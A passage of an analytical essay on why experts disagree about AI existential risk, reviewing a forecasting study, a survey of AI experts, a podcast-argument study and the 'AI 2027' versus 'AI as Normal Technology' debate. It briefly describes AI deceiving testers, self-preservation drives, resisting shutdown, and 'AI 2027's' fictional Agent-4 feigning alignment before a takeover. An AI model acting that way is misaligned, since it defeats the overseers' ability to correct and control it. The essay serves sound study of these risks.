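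The skeptics and the concerned group knew each other's arguments but gave them different weight, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem. After the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Each group's summaries of the other's case mostly matched what the other group had written itself.

### Whose change of mind counts

The groups also trusted different people. If at least three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. If the median superforecaster came to think that there was at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would also become somewhat more worried, so its members trusted the superforecasters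 a little more than the skeptics trusted the alignment researchers.

The groups split the same way on how much solving the alignment problem would change their risk estimates. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work. If there was one, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate to 2%, while the median skeptic would stay at 0.1%. A panel chosen by the concerned group would have decided whether a solution counted, and distrust of that panel may explain why the skeptics' estimate wouldn't change.

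Rosenberg and colleagues take this distrust as evidence that the disagreement goes beyond facts about AI. That is plausible, but the distrust could also result from the disagreement. Gus said the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, and that their reasons for changing their minds would matter more than the change itself. Someone who thinks a group is badly wrong about AI today has a good reason to ignore its opinion in 2030, whatever their general views on theory and evidence.

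### Outlook or profession

The study can't show that outlook causes the difference in risk estimates, because the two groups differed in many other ways. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who had built their reputations on questions where base rates work well. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers, whose work often consists of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. Each group may have trusted the kind of evidence its work had taught it to use. Karger and colleagues had found the same division between specialists and generalists in the 2022 tournament, so repeating the comparison doesn't separate profession from outlook. A study would need to include worried superforecasters and unworried safety researchers to do that.

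Personality may also matter. The skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience, but nobody tested this.

The researchers also picked people from opposite ends of the debate. If they had included more people with views in between, they might have found many who trusted theory on some questions and precedent on others. The evidence about outlook consists of quotations from forum posts, calls and a survey. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't score participants on how much they trusted theory or check whether that trust predicted their forecasts. The quotations are good evidence that these ways of thinking exist, but much weaker evidence of how common they are or how much of the gap they explain.

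### Rules of evidence as cruxes

Other people who follow the debate have drawn up similar lists. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wanted to explain why most machine learning researchers seemed so calm, although 48% of those who answered a 2022 survey had given at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome. He suggested four differences in mindset:

- Some people make cautious predictions, and others make cautious decisions. Someone planning a toll bridge should assume that few drivers will pay when estimating revenue, but should build it to carry far more traffic than expected.
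- Some wait for a clear alarm before they act, and others act on early signs.
- Some assume that advanced AI will be like familiar AI, and others try to allow for what might be new about it.
- Some think of extinction as an abstract idea, and others as something that would kill their own family.

A post called *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* lists four disagreements about how to form beliefs or make decisions. Its author had studied the subject for a PhD but warns that the list rests on personal impressions. Two of the disagreements closely match the study. They are whether a chain of reasoning can justify serious concern without direct evidence, and whether to trust specific arguments about AI or broad comparisons with the past. The other two are how far to defer to other people's judgment and how much risk to tolerate. A *Washington Post* article quoted in *Big bang, low bar*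 gives an example of the disagreement about direct evidence, dismissing extinction from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk".

Several items on these lists can't explain why people give different probabilities. Tolerance for risk, caution in decisions and waiting for an alarm affect what people do about a given chance of disaster. Even among the study's skeptics, several thought a 1% risk was alarmingly high, and one wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity.

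Bensinger's third item and the first two meta-cruxes could explain the gap. A reader who wanted to revise Bensinger's first item described a similar disagreement, perhaps the main one among machine learning researchers, about how much abstract arguments can establish without direct evidence. The reader also doubted that the survey answers meant much, because people who distrust such arguments may write down 10% without really considering extinction as a possibility.

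A rule of evidence can be a crux by the usual definition. If Gus started to trust long theoretical arguments, that would probably require raising the estimate a good deal. But a concerned participant who gave up theory would have less reason to lower theirs, because they would still have the precedent of the large mammals. Nor would every skeptic who trusted theory be persuaded by this theory. Dean read two papers about why AI might seek power and rejected their specific arguments, objecting that the first applied only to AI with narrow goals. The effects of agreeing about deference are even less symmetrical. If everyone agreed to defer to experts, their estimates would move closer together, but *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* predicts that they would move further apart if everyone agreed to think for themselves.

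Testing a rule of evidence takes many cases. Rosenberg and colleagues propose finding out whether people who trust theoretical arguments also trust them in other debates, and whether they forecast more or less accurately than others. Someone could also collect past predictions that a new technology would transform or ruin the world, and count how many came true. A sample of twenty would almost certainly contain at least one success if such predictions are right one time in five, but would have only an 18% chance of containing any if they are right one time in a hundred. So we could learn a lot from a modest sample, but only if both sides agreed on which predictions belonged in it before they saw the results. Otherwise each side would have a reason to call the unfavorable cases irrelevant.

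Results from other fields suggest that a joint test would be worth running even if nobody switched sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had designed studies with their opponents. They rarely gave up their original theories, but about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar had learned when their own intuition holds and when their opponent's does. A test of theory against precedent could well end the same way, with each working for some kinds of question. The two sides would then have to decide which kind of question AI is.

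## Two clusters of belief in a 2025 survey of AI experts

The 2023 study relied mainly on quotations as evidence that skeptics and concerned participants had different outlooks. Researchers can also test for this with a survey, by checking whether people's answers to separate questions are correlated. Severin Field did this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and concluded that AI experts have two distinct worldviews.

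### Nine statements

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% responded, or 111 people. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from 42 interviews with AI experts by another researcher, Vael Gates. A language model extracted the objections to AI safety, and Field reworded the top nine. The survey therefore covers sceptics' common objections and would miss any disagreement that rarely came up in the interviews.

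The table gives average ratings for the four statements on which safety researchers and academics differed most and for two statements about what AI will be like. AGI here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
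| We can always turn AIs off | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers and academics were only about a third of a point apart on whether AIs will try to preserve themselves (the last row), but 1.6 points apart on whether people could turn such an AI off. The small gap is surprising because self-preservation seems like a belief the others would follow from.

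The safety researchers' averages in these comparisons almost certainly come from only seven people, because they are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example). The researchers were all fellows of one programme, so they may not be typical of their field. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* concluded that leaders and key thinkers on the subject have a wide range of views.

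### Tools and agents

Field then measured the correlation between the ratings of each pair of statements. A correlation, written r, is 0 if one rating doesn't help predict the other, and 1 or −1 if it predicts the other perfectly. Field's diagram links two statements only if r is at least 0.25 and p is below 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce so large a correlation less than 5% of the time. The p-values in the appendix imply that only about 80 people rated both statements in a pair. With that many people, a correlation of 0.22 is enough to bring p below 0.05, so in practice the 0.25 threshold determines which links appear.

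Field sees two clusters in the diagram. People with the "AI as a controllable tool" view tend to think that AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that others overstate the risks. They also want AGI sooner. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives of their own and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The statement about turning AIs off got an average rating of 3.4 from people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 from people who never wanted it.

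But the diagram groups statements, so it doesn't show that the experts themselves form two groups. The same links would appear if experts ranged gradually from one extreme to the other, with most of them in the middle. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed with statements from both clusters, since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

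### How tightly the beliefs go together

Field chose the statements in the diagram because they had the strongest correlations, but the diagram has no numbers on its links. The appendix gives figures for 15 of the 36 possible pairs, all involving one of two statements that the diagram leaves out.

| Statement | r with "AGI is too far away to worry about" | r with "some AIs may deserve moral concern" |
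|---|---|---|
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | −0.01 | |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | −0.31 | 0.13 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives | −0.29 | 0.33 |
| Safety work slows progress | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Researchers should be concerned | −0.24 | 0.11 |

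Squaring the correlation between two answers gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5² = 25%. The largest correlation in the table, 0.33, gives 11%, and the average share over all 15 pairs is 5%.

Suppose we know whether an expert is in the more sceptical half of the sample on one statement, and use that to guess which half they are in on another. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 between the answers raises this to 61%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 67%.

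An outlook that shapes both answers could explain more than 11% of the variation in each. If it affects both equally and nothing else connects them, its correlation with each answer must be about 0.57, because 0.57 × 0.57 is about 0.33, the correlation between the answers. The outlook then explains about a third of the variation in each answer. Ratings are also noisy, since someone who ticks 3 today might tick 4 tomorrow, and noise weakens correlations. If only 60% of the variation in each rating is stable, the correlation between the underlying beliefs is 0.33 / 0.6 = 0.55.

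Even with these allowances, the published figures suggest loose worldviews. An expert's opinion on one statement helps predict their opinion on another, but most of the variation has other causes. The links in the diagram may be stronger than these figures suggest, though some of them join statements that mean nearly the same thing. For example, someone who thinks that catastrophic risks are overstated would naturally also say that researchers needn't worry about them.

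### Why beliefs go together

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this kind of pattern constraint, meaning how well we can predict a person's other attitudes once we know one of them. For example, an American who opposed expanding Social Security would probably also oppose federal aid to education. In 1958, the average association between two domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates for Congress and 0.23 among voters. Field's eight correlations with "AGI is too far away" have an average size of 0.24, so on this statement at least, AI experts look more like Converse's voters than his candidates. The comparison is rough because Converse used a different statistic.

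Constraint has several possible sources, and Converse thought strict logic was the least important. Some of Field's correlations do look like inferences, though. For example, if existing methods can produce AGI, it is probably not very far away, and an AI without goals has no reason to resist being turned off.

A **common cause** would also produce correlations, as in the earlier example of five claims that all depend on one belief about abrupt change. Converse used the term "crowning postures" for beliefs that hold many narrower opinions together, such as the social Darwinist's faith in the survival of the fittest. The idea that AI is a tool could be one of these.

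People may also learn from their group which beliefs belong together. Converse's example was the Shakers, a religious community who dressed plainly and withdrew from the world. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to dislike technology too, but the Shakers prized it and invented an early washing machine. Each community thought its own combination of beliefs was natural. The same could be true of AI safety researchers, who read and meet one another, and of engineers in industry.

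Even a group as small as the safety researchers in this sample can create a correlation between two statements. If the ratings of "risks are overstated" and "we can always turn AIs off" were unrelated among the safety researchers, and also among everyone else, they would still have a correlation of about 0.14 in the whole sample, because seven people gave both statements very low ratings. That is more than half the correlation required for a link in the diagram.

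Finally, some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. This would create correlations between unrelated statements, but it doesn't seem to explain much here. "AGI is too far away" has an average correlation of 0.27 with the other four sceptical statements and −0.28 with the three opposing ones. Habitual agreement would push all of these correlations upwards, making the positive ones larger in magnitude than the negative ones, but they are about the same size.

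The other three explanations remain possible, and a single survey can't distinguish between them. They have different implications for the search for cruxes. If people inferred each belief from the one before it, changing someone's mind about an early belief should change the rest. But if people picked up the whole set from colleagues, refuting one belief may not change the others.

Converse also defined constraint as the chance that a change in one belief would force a change in another. This definition is much closer to the idea of a crux, but correlations from a single round of answers don't measure this kind of constraint. Field could have measured it, because participants rated the statements again after reading a short text. The texts included a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold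 Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. But no text clearly changed anyone's ratings, so Field couldn't test whether a change in one belief led to changes in others.

Field takes this resistance as evidence of robust worldviews. The evidence is weak, because the reading took under five minutes and only about twenty people saw each text. People whose opinions rest on many separate considerations wouldn't have changed their minds much either.

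Repeated surveys over a longer period would be more informative. Converse warned that correlations across a group are weak evidence of how any one person's beliefs fit together, so he also looked at people who had answered the same questions about two years apart. On a typical issue, only about thirteen in twenty people took the same side both times, compared with ten expected by chance. He concluded that many voters had no settled opinion on these issues. Nobody has published the same check for Field's experts.

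### Whether sceptics are just unfamiliar with the arguments

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. One term tested in the survey was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it. But in the table of results, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% knew something about it. The table is the better source, since it breaks the answers down by term and by profession.

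Familiarity with this term correlated at −0.30 with the belief that people can always turn AIs off and at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, but at only 0.09 with the belief that researchers should be concerned. Familiarity with the alignment problem, a much better-known idea, was hardly related to any of these beliefs. It is also unclear whether learning the term changes people's beliefs, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

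Technical knowledge was related to scepticism in much the same way. The more familiar experts were with Markov random fields, a specialised kind of statistical model, the more they thought that AGI was too far away to worry about (r = 0.28). So one could just as easily argue that worried experts don't know enough about machine learning. Each group has probably read more of its own literature.

### Surveys that sort people into groups

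Other researchers have used statistical methods to group the experts themselves by how similar their answers are. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) grouped about 2,200 US scientists who had published on AI by how likely they thought AI was to bring four benefits, such as better health, and four harms, such as greater inequality. The best model had five groups. The largest, with 41% of the scientists, expected both large benefits and serious harms. Scientists who expected mainly benefits made up 23% and those who expected mainly harms 21%, so fewer than half fitted a simple division into optimists and pessimists.

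The number and size of such groups depend partly on the method. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the version that Bao and two co-authors published in 2025. In that version, the group that expected both benefits and harms was still 41%, but the group that expected mainly harms had shrunk to 9.5%, and the group with no strong view had grown from 9% to 29%.

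Bao also found a possible common cause outside AI, scientists' economic views. On a five-point scale of economic conservatism, those who expected mainly harms averaged 2.26 and those who expected mainly benefits averaged 2.84. Political views may well affect expectations about inequality and jobs, but they could matter less for extinction, which the survey didn't ask about.

A general sensitivity to risk may also explain part of the correlation between experts' answers, as some of the 2022 tournament's results suggested. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community* (2026) divides 5,255 members of the US public into four groups by their attitudes to AI. The group least concerned about AI also considered dangerous driving in their community less serious than the other groups did. This supports the explanation only if experts are similar to the public.

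O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers in their own, larger survey what one thing worried them most. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. About 95% of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were therefore more worried about something else, even though the roughly fivefold difference between the groups looks like strong evidence of a crux.

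## Reasons for disagreement extracted from podcast interviews

The experts in Field's survey could only react to nine prewritten statements, whereas people in an interview choose their own reasons. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI language models to extract such reasons from a podcast and find where optimists and pessimists disagree. The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, is an AI researcher whose interviews usually last two or three hours. A September 2026 revision of the study changed some of the results considerably.

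Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk in the revised study, 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The speakers include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but also the comedian Duncan Trussell and the television host Tucker Carlson, and many of them haven't studied the arguments closely. The guests also spoke to Fridman and not to one another. The models found disagreements by comparing transcripts, and a short conversation between the guests might have cleared up some of these.

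### Rebuilding an argument from an interview

Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately listed each guest's conclusions about AI, the premises behind them and the links between the premises. A model from OpenAI then compared the two lists and chose one or combined them. Every premise belongs to one of five types. The examples come from the interviews with LeCun and Yampolskiy.

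| Type | What the speaker asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What a word covers | "Existential risk" means that humanity is destroyed |
| Current fact | Something is or was the case, with no reason given | Today's AI systems already behave in unintended ways |
| Forecast | Something will happen, with no cause given | Society will keep improving its safeguards as AI improves |
| Cause | One thing brings about or prevents another | Gradual progress gives people time to develop safety measures |
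| Value | Something is good or bad | It would be bad if humanity were destroyed |

Truong and colleagues separate the types of disagreement because they expect different remedies to work for each. Research can help resolve disagreements about facts and causes, while a clash of values may need negotiation. If optimists and pessimists mainly disagreed about values, discoveries about AI would not resolve their disagreement.

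People rarely state every step of an argument. LeCun told Fridman that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements, and that society will improve AI's safeguards the same way. His argument also depends on the premise that AI safety will develop like the safety of other complex technologies. He didn't say this, so the models added it, with a confidence of 75 out of 100. In the first version of the study, 96% of the arguments about AI needed at least one addition. About half of all causal premises were additions. So were more than 90% of the value premises, probably because people rarely say explicitly that extinction is bad.

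A pessimist would first attack the premise that the models added for LeCun, but other premises could fill the same gap in his argument. LeCun might believe only that AI's faults will show up in small accidents before they cause large ones, a narrower claim that is easier to defend. If a model adds a stronger premise than the speaker holds, the comparison will contain a disagreement that the speaker wouldn't recognise.

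Two people independently checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments, from thirty speakers. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 of the arguments without reservations. This is good evidence that the models reported what guests said. It is weaker evidence that guests held the unstated premises the models added, because a reviewer can judge whether a premise is reasonable but not whether the speaker believes it. Truong and colleagues assume that speakers try to be coherent but not that they are sincere, and the guests may also have had reasons they did not share.

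### Root and derivative divergences

The models compared 9,182 pairs, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion, and judged that the two conclusions contradict each other in 82% of them. In the other pairs, both speakers could be right. For example, AI might help prevent pandemics and also help a dictator spy on everyone.

When two arguments contradict each other, they usually do so in several places. Suppose an optimist thinks AI will improve slowly, so governments will have time to regulate it, and a pessimist thinks it will improve quickly, so they won't. They disagree about both speed and regulation, but if they agreed about speed, they would agree about regulation too. Truong and colleagues call the conflict over speed a root divergence and the conflict over regulation a derivative one. If the two also disagree about whether AIs will want power, that is another root divergence,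 because agreeing about speed wouldn't resolve it.

In the 7,477 pairs that the authors analysed by type, the models found about 1.7 roots per pair (12,761 in total) and about 0.9 derivative divergences per pair. So most of the conflicts the models found were independent of one another, and settling one root would often leave another.

The figure of 1.7 may not support the few-cruxes answer, because a root isn't necessarily a crux. The models identify a root by its place in an argument, and nobody asked the guests how much giving it up would change their view. A guest might concede a root and keep the same view for reasons that never came up. Most arguments in the first version were also too short to include twelve independent disagreements like Barnett's, since they had between five and ten premises.

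### LeCun and Yampolskiy compared

Fridman has interviewed both LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are at opposite extremes of the debate. The first version of the study includes the full reconstruction of each man's argument.

LeCun's argument has 12 premises. He expects AI to improve gradually, one ability at a time, which would give people time to make it safe. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that people can control how AI behaves through its design. He concludes that a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence that wipes out humanity is implausible. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists this expectation of gradual change as typical of sceptics.

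Yampolskiy argues from 31 premises that people couldn't adequately control a superintelligence and that it would probably be catastrophic. He thinks that a single failure could be fatal, that no test can rule out that an AI is deceiving its makers, and that an attacker needs to find only one weakness. He also thinks that there is no agreed set of values to give an AI, because people disagree about ethics, and that malevolent people may use it to cause suffering.

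The models traced the disagreement to a conflict between LeCun's premise that "AI behavior can be controlled through design" and Yampolskiy's premise that controlling a superintelligence is "fundamentally impossible". They classified this as a conflict about current fact, although Yampolskiy was talking about a kind of system that nobody had built.

This is a sensible place to locate the disagreement, but it doesn't explain much, because whether people can control a superintelligence is almost the main question. Yampolskiy repeats his answer to it in his conclusion. The two premises could also both be true, if design lets people control AI only up to some level of ability.

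Yampolskiy also gave Fridman a reason that sounds deeper. He said that modern AI's abilities and dangers are unpredictable because people don't design it directly, and it emerges from a training process they poorly understand. The models' reconstruction lists this alongside many other reasons and doesn't make the claim about control depend on it. If the models had placed it underneath that claim, they might have found a different root.

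The reconstructed arguments can also help to judge whether control is a double crux. If LeCun gave up his premise about control, he would still believe that intelligent systems don't seek power, so he might not become very worried. If Yampolskiy accepted that control is possible, he would still fear malevolent users, who would find a controllable AI more useful than an uncontrollable one. Both would probably change their estimates a good deal, but neither would have to adopt the other's conclusion. Yampolskiy also doesn't need to deny LeCun's important premise that progress will be gradual. Yudkowsky responded in much the same way to Christiano's view that takeoff would be gradual.

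### Which types of premise divide the two sides

The table shows the average share of root divergences of each type, and the share we would expect if root divergences had the same mix of types as the premises in the two arguments.

| Type | Share of roots, revised study | Expected from the mix of premises | Share of roots, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40% | 29% | 37% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% | 27% |
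| Current fact | 19% | 39% | 19% |
| Value | 11% | 17% | 1% |
| Definition | 4% | 5% | 17% |

Optimists and pessimists disagree about causes and forecasts more often than expected, and about current facts only half as often. This fits the 2023 study, in which the two groups knew each other's arguments but disagreed about what those arguments implied.

These percentages are based on less evidence than thousands of pairs would suggest, because all the pairs come from the same 193 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. One guest's unusual premise can appear in about a hundred pairs. Truong and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs, which gave a plausible range of 6 to 17 percentage points for the 11.5-point excess of causal roots. Counting every pair as separate evidence would have made the range about six times narrower.

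The models may account for some of the excess. Koçak, Puranam and a colleague earlier found that language models could identify the source of a conflict nearly as well as people, but too often attributed it to differences in causal beliefs. The models in the podcast study also gave different answers fairly often. The DeepSeek and Anthropic models both found a given conflict about 74% of the time, and their answers matched on its exact location about 60% of the time. Both matched the final decision about whether a conflict was a root in 72.5% of cases. The human reviewers checked only the models' reconstructions of each argument, so nobody has tested the comparisons in the same way.

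The shares for values and definitions changed a lot between the two versions, while the other three barely changed. The first version looked for a single root in each pair, the earliest point of conflict, so it may have missed independent disagreements about values that came later in an argument. Even so, 11% is low, and the method can find such disagreements where they are common. When Truong and colleagues also studied what guests said about AI and human relationships, about 30% of the roots concerned values.

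The 11% probably includes some disagreements that aren't moral. When a model gave a conflict a label outside the five types, Truong and colleagues chose a type by hand. The chemist Lee Cronin and Bostrom disagreed about whether anyone can validly assign a probability to an AI catastrophe, and they classified this as a conflict over values. They did the same when the investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the argument for catastrophe can be falsified. Only eleven conflicts about existential risk needed relabelling, but the five types don't include disagreements about what counts as evidence, so the results don't show how common these are among Fridman's guests. Hanson and Yudkowsky ended up with that kind of disagreement in 2008, and so did many participants in the 2023 study.

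### Seventy mechanisms

The models then grouped the arguments on each side by mechanism, meaning how the predicted outcome would come about, which gave 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones. The authors sorted all 70 by hand under five questions. The numbers in brackets are counts of arguments.

| Question | Optimistic mechanisms | Pessimistic mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly can AI become powerful enough to be decisive? | 8 (21) | 5 (35) |
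| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep it under control? | 12 (29) | 8 (35) |
| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting on its own? | 2 (12) | 7 (16) |
| Will advanced AI protect humanity or replace it? | 7 (20) | 6 (16) |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 9 (19) | 6 (13) |
| **Total** | **38 (101)** | **32 (115)** |

The most common pessimistic mechanism, used by 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence pursues its own goals and displaces humanity. The most common optimistic one, used by 10 speakers, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Each accounts for only 10–12% of the arguments on its side. Of the 70 mechanisms, 29 appear in only one argument each.

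This variety supports the many-judgments answer more than the figure of 1.7 roots per pair did. Two people may have only one or two independent conflicts, but another pair may have different ones, much as the best crux varied between pairs in the 2023 study. But the number of mechanisms exaggerates the variety, because three of the largest pessimistic ones overlap heavily: technology outpaces human control, AI progress outpaces safety work, and self-improving AI escapes control.

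Some of the variety may also come from the dates of the interviews. Fridman's podcast goes back to 2018, so the models can compare what an optimist said before ChatGPT with what a pessimist said years after it. Across all topics, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic were about 47% higher after ChatGPT came out. Some guests who saw no path to superintelligence in 2019 may well see one now, and would then disagree less with the pessimists than their old interviews suggest.

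An optimistic conclusion in this study doesn't always mean a low probability of extinction either. Four speakers hope that machines will carry life from Earth to other planets even if biological humans die out, and the models labeled this optimistic. Two others expect machines to outlast humans because machines are better at surviving in space, and the models labeled this pessimistic. The two groups make nearly the same forecast and seem to differ mostly in how they feel about it.

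### Emergence against design

In the abstract of the first version of *Why They Disagree* (December 2025), Truong and colleagues wrote that differences over existential risk "arise fundamentally" from causal premises about design versus emergence. In the design view, AI is an artefact that people can shape and control, while in the emergence view, it develops in ways that produce new and uncontrollable behaviour. They tie the dispute to this contrast less firmly in the revised abstract.

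The more cautious wording fits the numbers better. Only 37% of the roots in the first version were causal, so causal roots about design and emergence made up at most that share of the total. Other types of root can also reflect the contrast between design and emergence, as the conflict between LeCun and Yampolskiy does, but nobody counted how many do.

The contrast between design and emergence came from the authors' reading of the models' results. In the first version, the models sorted 518 causal roots under 63 questions, and the authors grouped these into 12 themes by hand. They then saw the contrast in all 12. In the revised study, the authors again did the last step themselves, matching the optimistic catalog with the pessimistic one. They know the debate well, and the contrast is much like the one between tools and agents that Field saw in the survey of AI experts. But they don't report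 whether other people, given the same 63 questions or 70 mechanisms, would find the same contrast.

A contrast can summarise almost any dispute if it is abstract enough. For the debate about jobs, the first version proposed a different contrast, between evolution and revolution, that is, whether past technologies are a guide to AI. The authors then put both contrasts under a broader heading, the limits of human rationality. A broader summary covers more of the disagreement, but it is harder to say what evidence would count against it.

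Many of the mechanisms fit the contrast. Five optimists argue that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave to humans. Two pessimists fear that networks of AIs will develop goals that no designer understands. But other mechanisms go against the contrast. Two optimists argue that complex systems are too unpredictable for any simple story about extinction to be credible, which makes emergence a reason to worry less. Two more expect rival AIs to keep one another in check, although nobody would have designed that balance. Seven pessimists fear that a few companies or governments will use AI to control whole populations, which would be most dangerous if the AI did exactly what its designers wanted. Five optimists simply think that other threats, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, deserve more attention.

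The contrast between design and emergence seems to describe an important part of the disagreement, mainly whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it. About 30% of the arguments in the two catalogs concern that question. The rest would fit the contrast only under a looser reading of "design" and "emergence", and even then the optimists who appeal to unpredictability would be on the wrong side.

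Even where the contrast fits, it may not give the two sides anything to check. In the first version, Truong and colleagues thought that experiments or simulations could directly address a few questions, such as what regulation would achieve. For others, including whether people can keep control of AI, they thought research could only narrow the range of possibilities. They thought evidence could do little to settle whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI or comes from how people use it. By their account, then, part of the dispute is a clash of worldviews, though it contains narrower questions that people can investigate.

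A better test would ask people who don't know a guest's opinion on existential risk to rate how far that guest sees complex systems in general as designed or emergent. They could base the ratings on the guest's comments about markets, biology or software. If the ratings predicted which guests were pessimistic about AI, that would be much stronger evidence of a common outlook than a contrast drawn from the arguments themselves. Fridman's long interviews would suit this test, because many of his guests spend most of their time talking about something other than AI.

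## What the authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree and disagree on

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", two widely read forecasts about AI, came out within two weeks of each other in April 2025. Unlike Fridman's guests, the two teams had to answer each other. They debated several times, and that November they signed a list of points they agreed on. Both teams also published new work on the same day in November 2026, so we can check whether events had brought their views closer.

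### A scenario and a worldview

*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors, tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional company that automates its own AI research. During 2027, its systems progress from doing all the coding to being superintelligent. Each generation is harder to supervise, and eventually a model called Agent-4 only pretends to share its makers' aims. The story has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, which the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, recaps in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on developing its AI, and AI takes over.

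"AI 2027" presents its scenario as a best guess, but its authors considered 2027 only the most likely single year for AGI. Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, while his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen thought there was a 50% chance by 2031.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet and, like them, to take decades to change the economy. They say the essay has the unusual goal of "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". They use "worldview" to mean a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another.

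That description is only partly accurate, because "AI as Normal Technology" also contains testable claims. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections. A few years of forecasting contests could show whether they are right.

"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. It argues that nobody has a sound basis for one, since there is no useful class of past cases and no precise model. So we can't measure the gap between it and "AI 2027" in log-odds, as Rosenberg and colleagues did for their skeptics and concerned participants.

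### Which claims stand or fall together

"AI as Normal Technology" starts from how slowly people change the way they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings, jobs and training. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

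Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence alone gives little power. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, and can alter the climate only because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they expect that people who use AI will rarely fall far behind AI acting alone. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much in it.

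Third, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that ordinary institutions can keep AI under control. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important tasks. Audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs would catch other failures. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI deceiving its testers an important engineering problem, and they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero.

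In the "AI 2027" scenario, AI automates AI research, which makes progress much faster, and the resulting systems have goals their makers didn't intend. The table is a rough judgment of what each group would have to give up if one of its claims were false.

| Claim | What falls with it | What could survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Essay:** AI spreads slowly | The gradual economic change, and much of the time for spotting failures while they are small | The view that intelligence alone gives little power |
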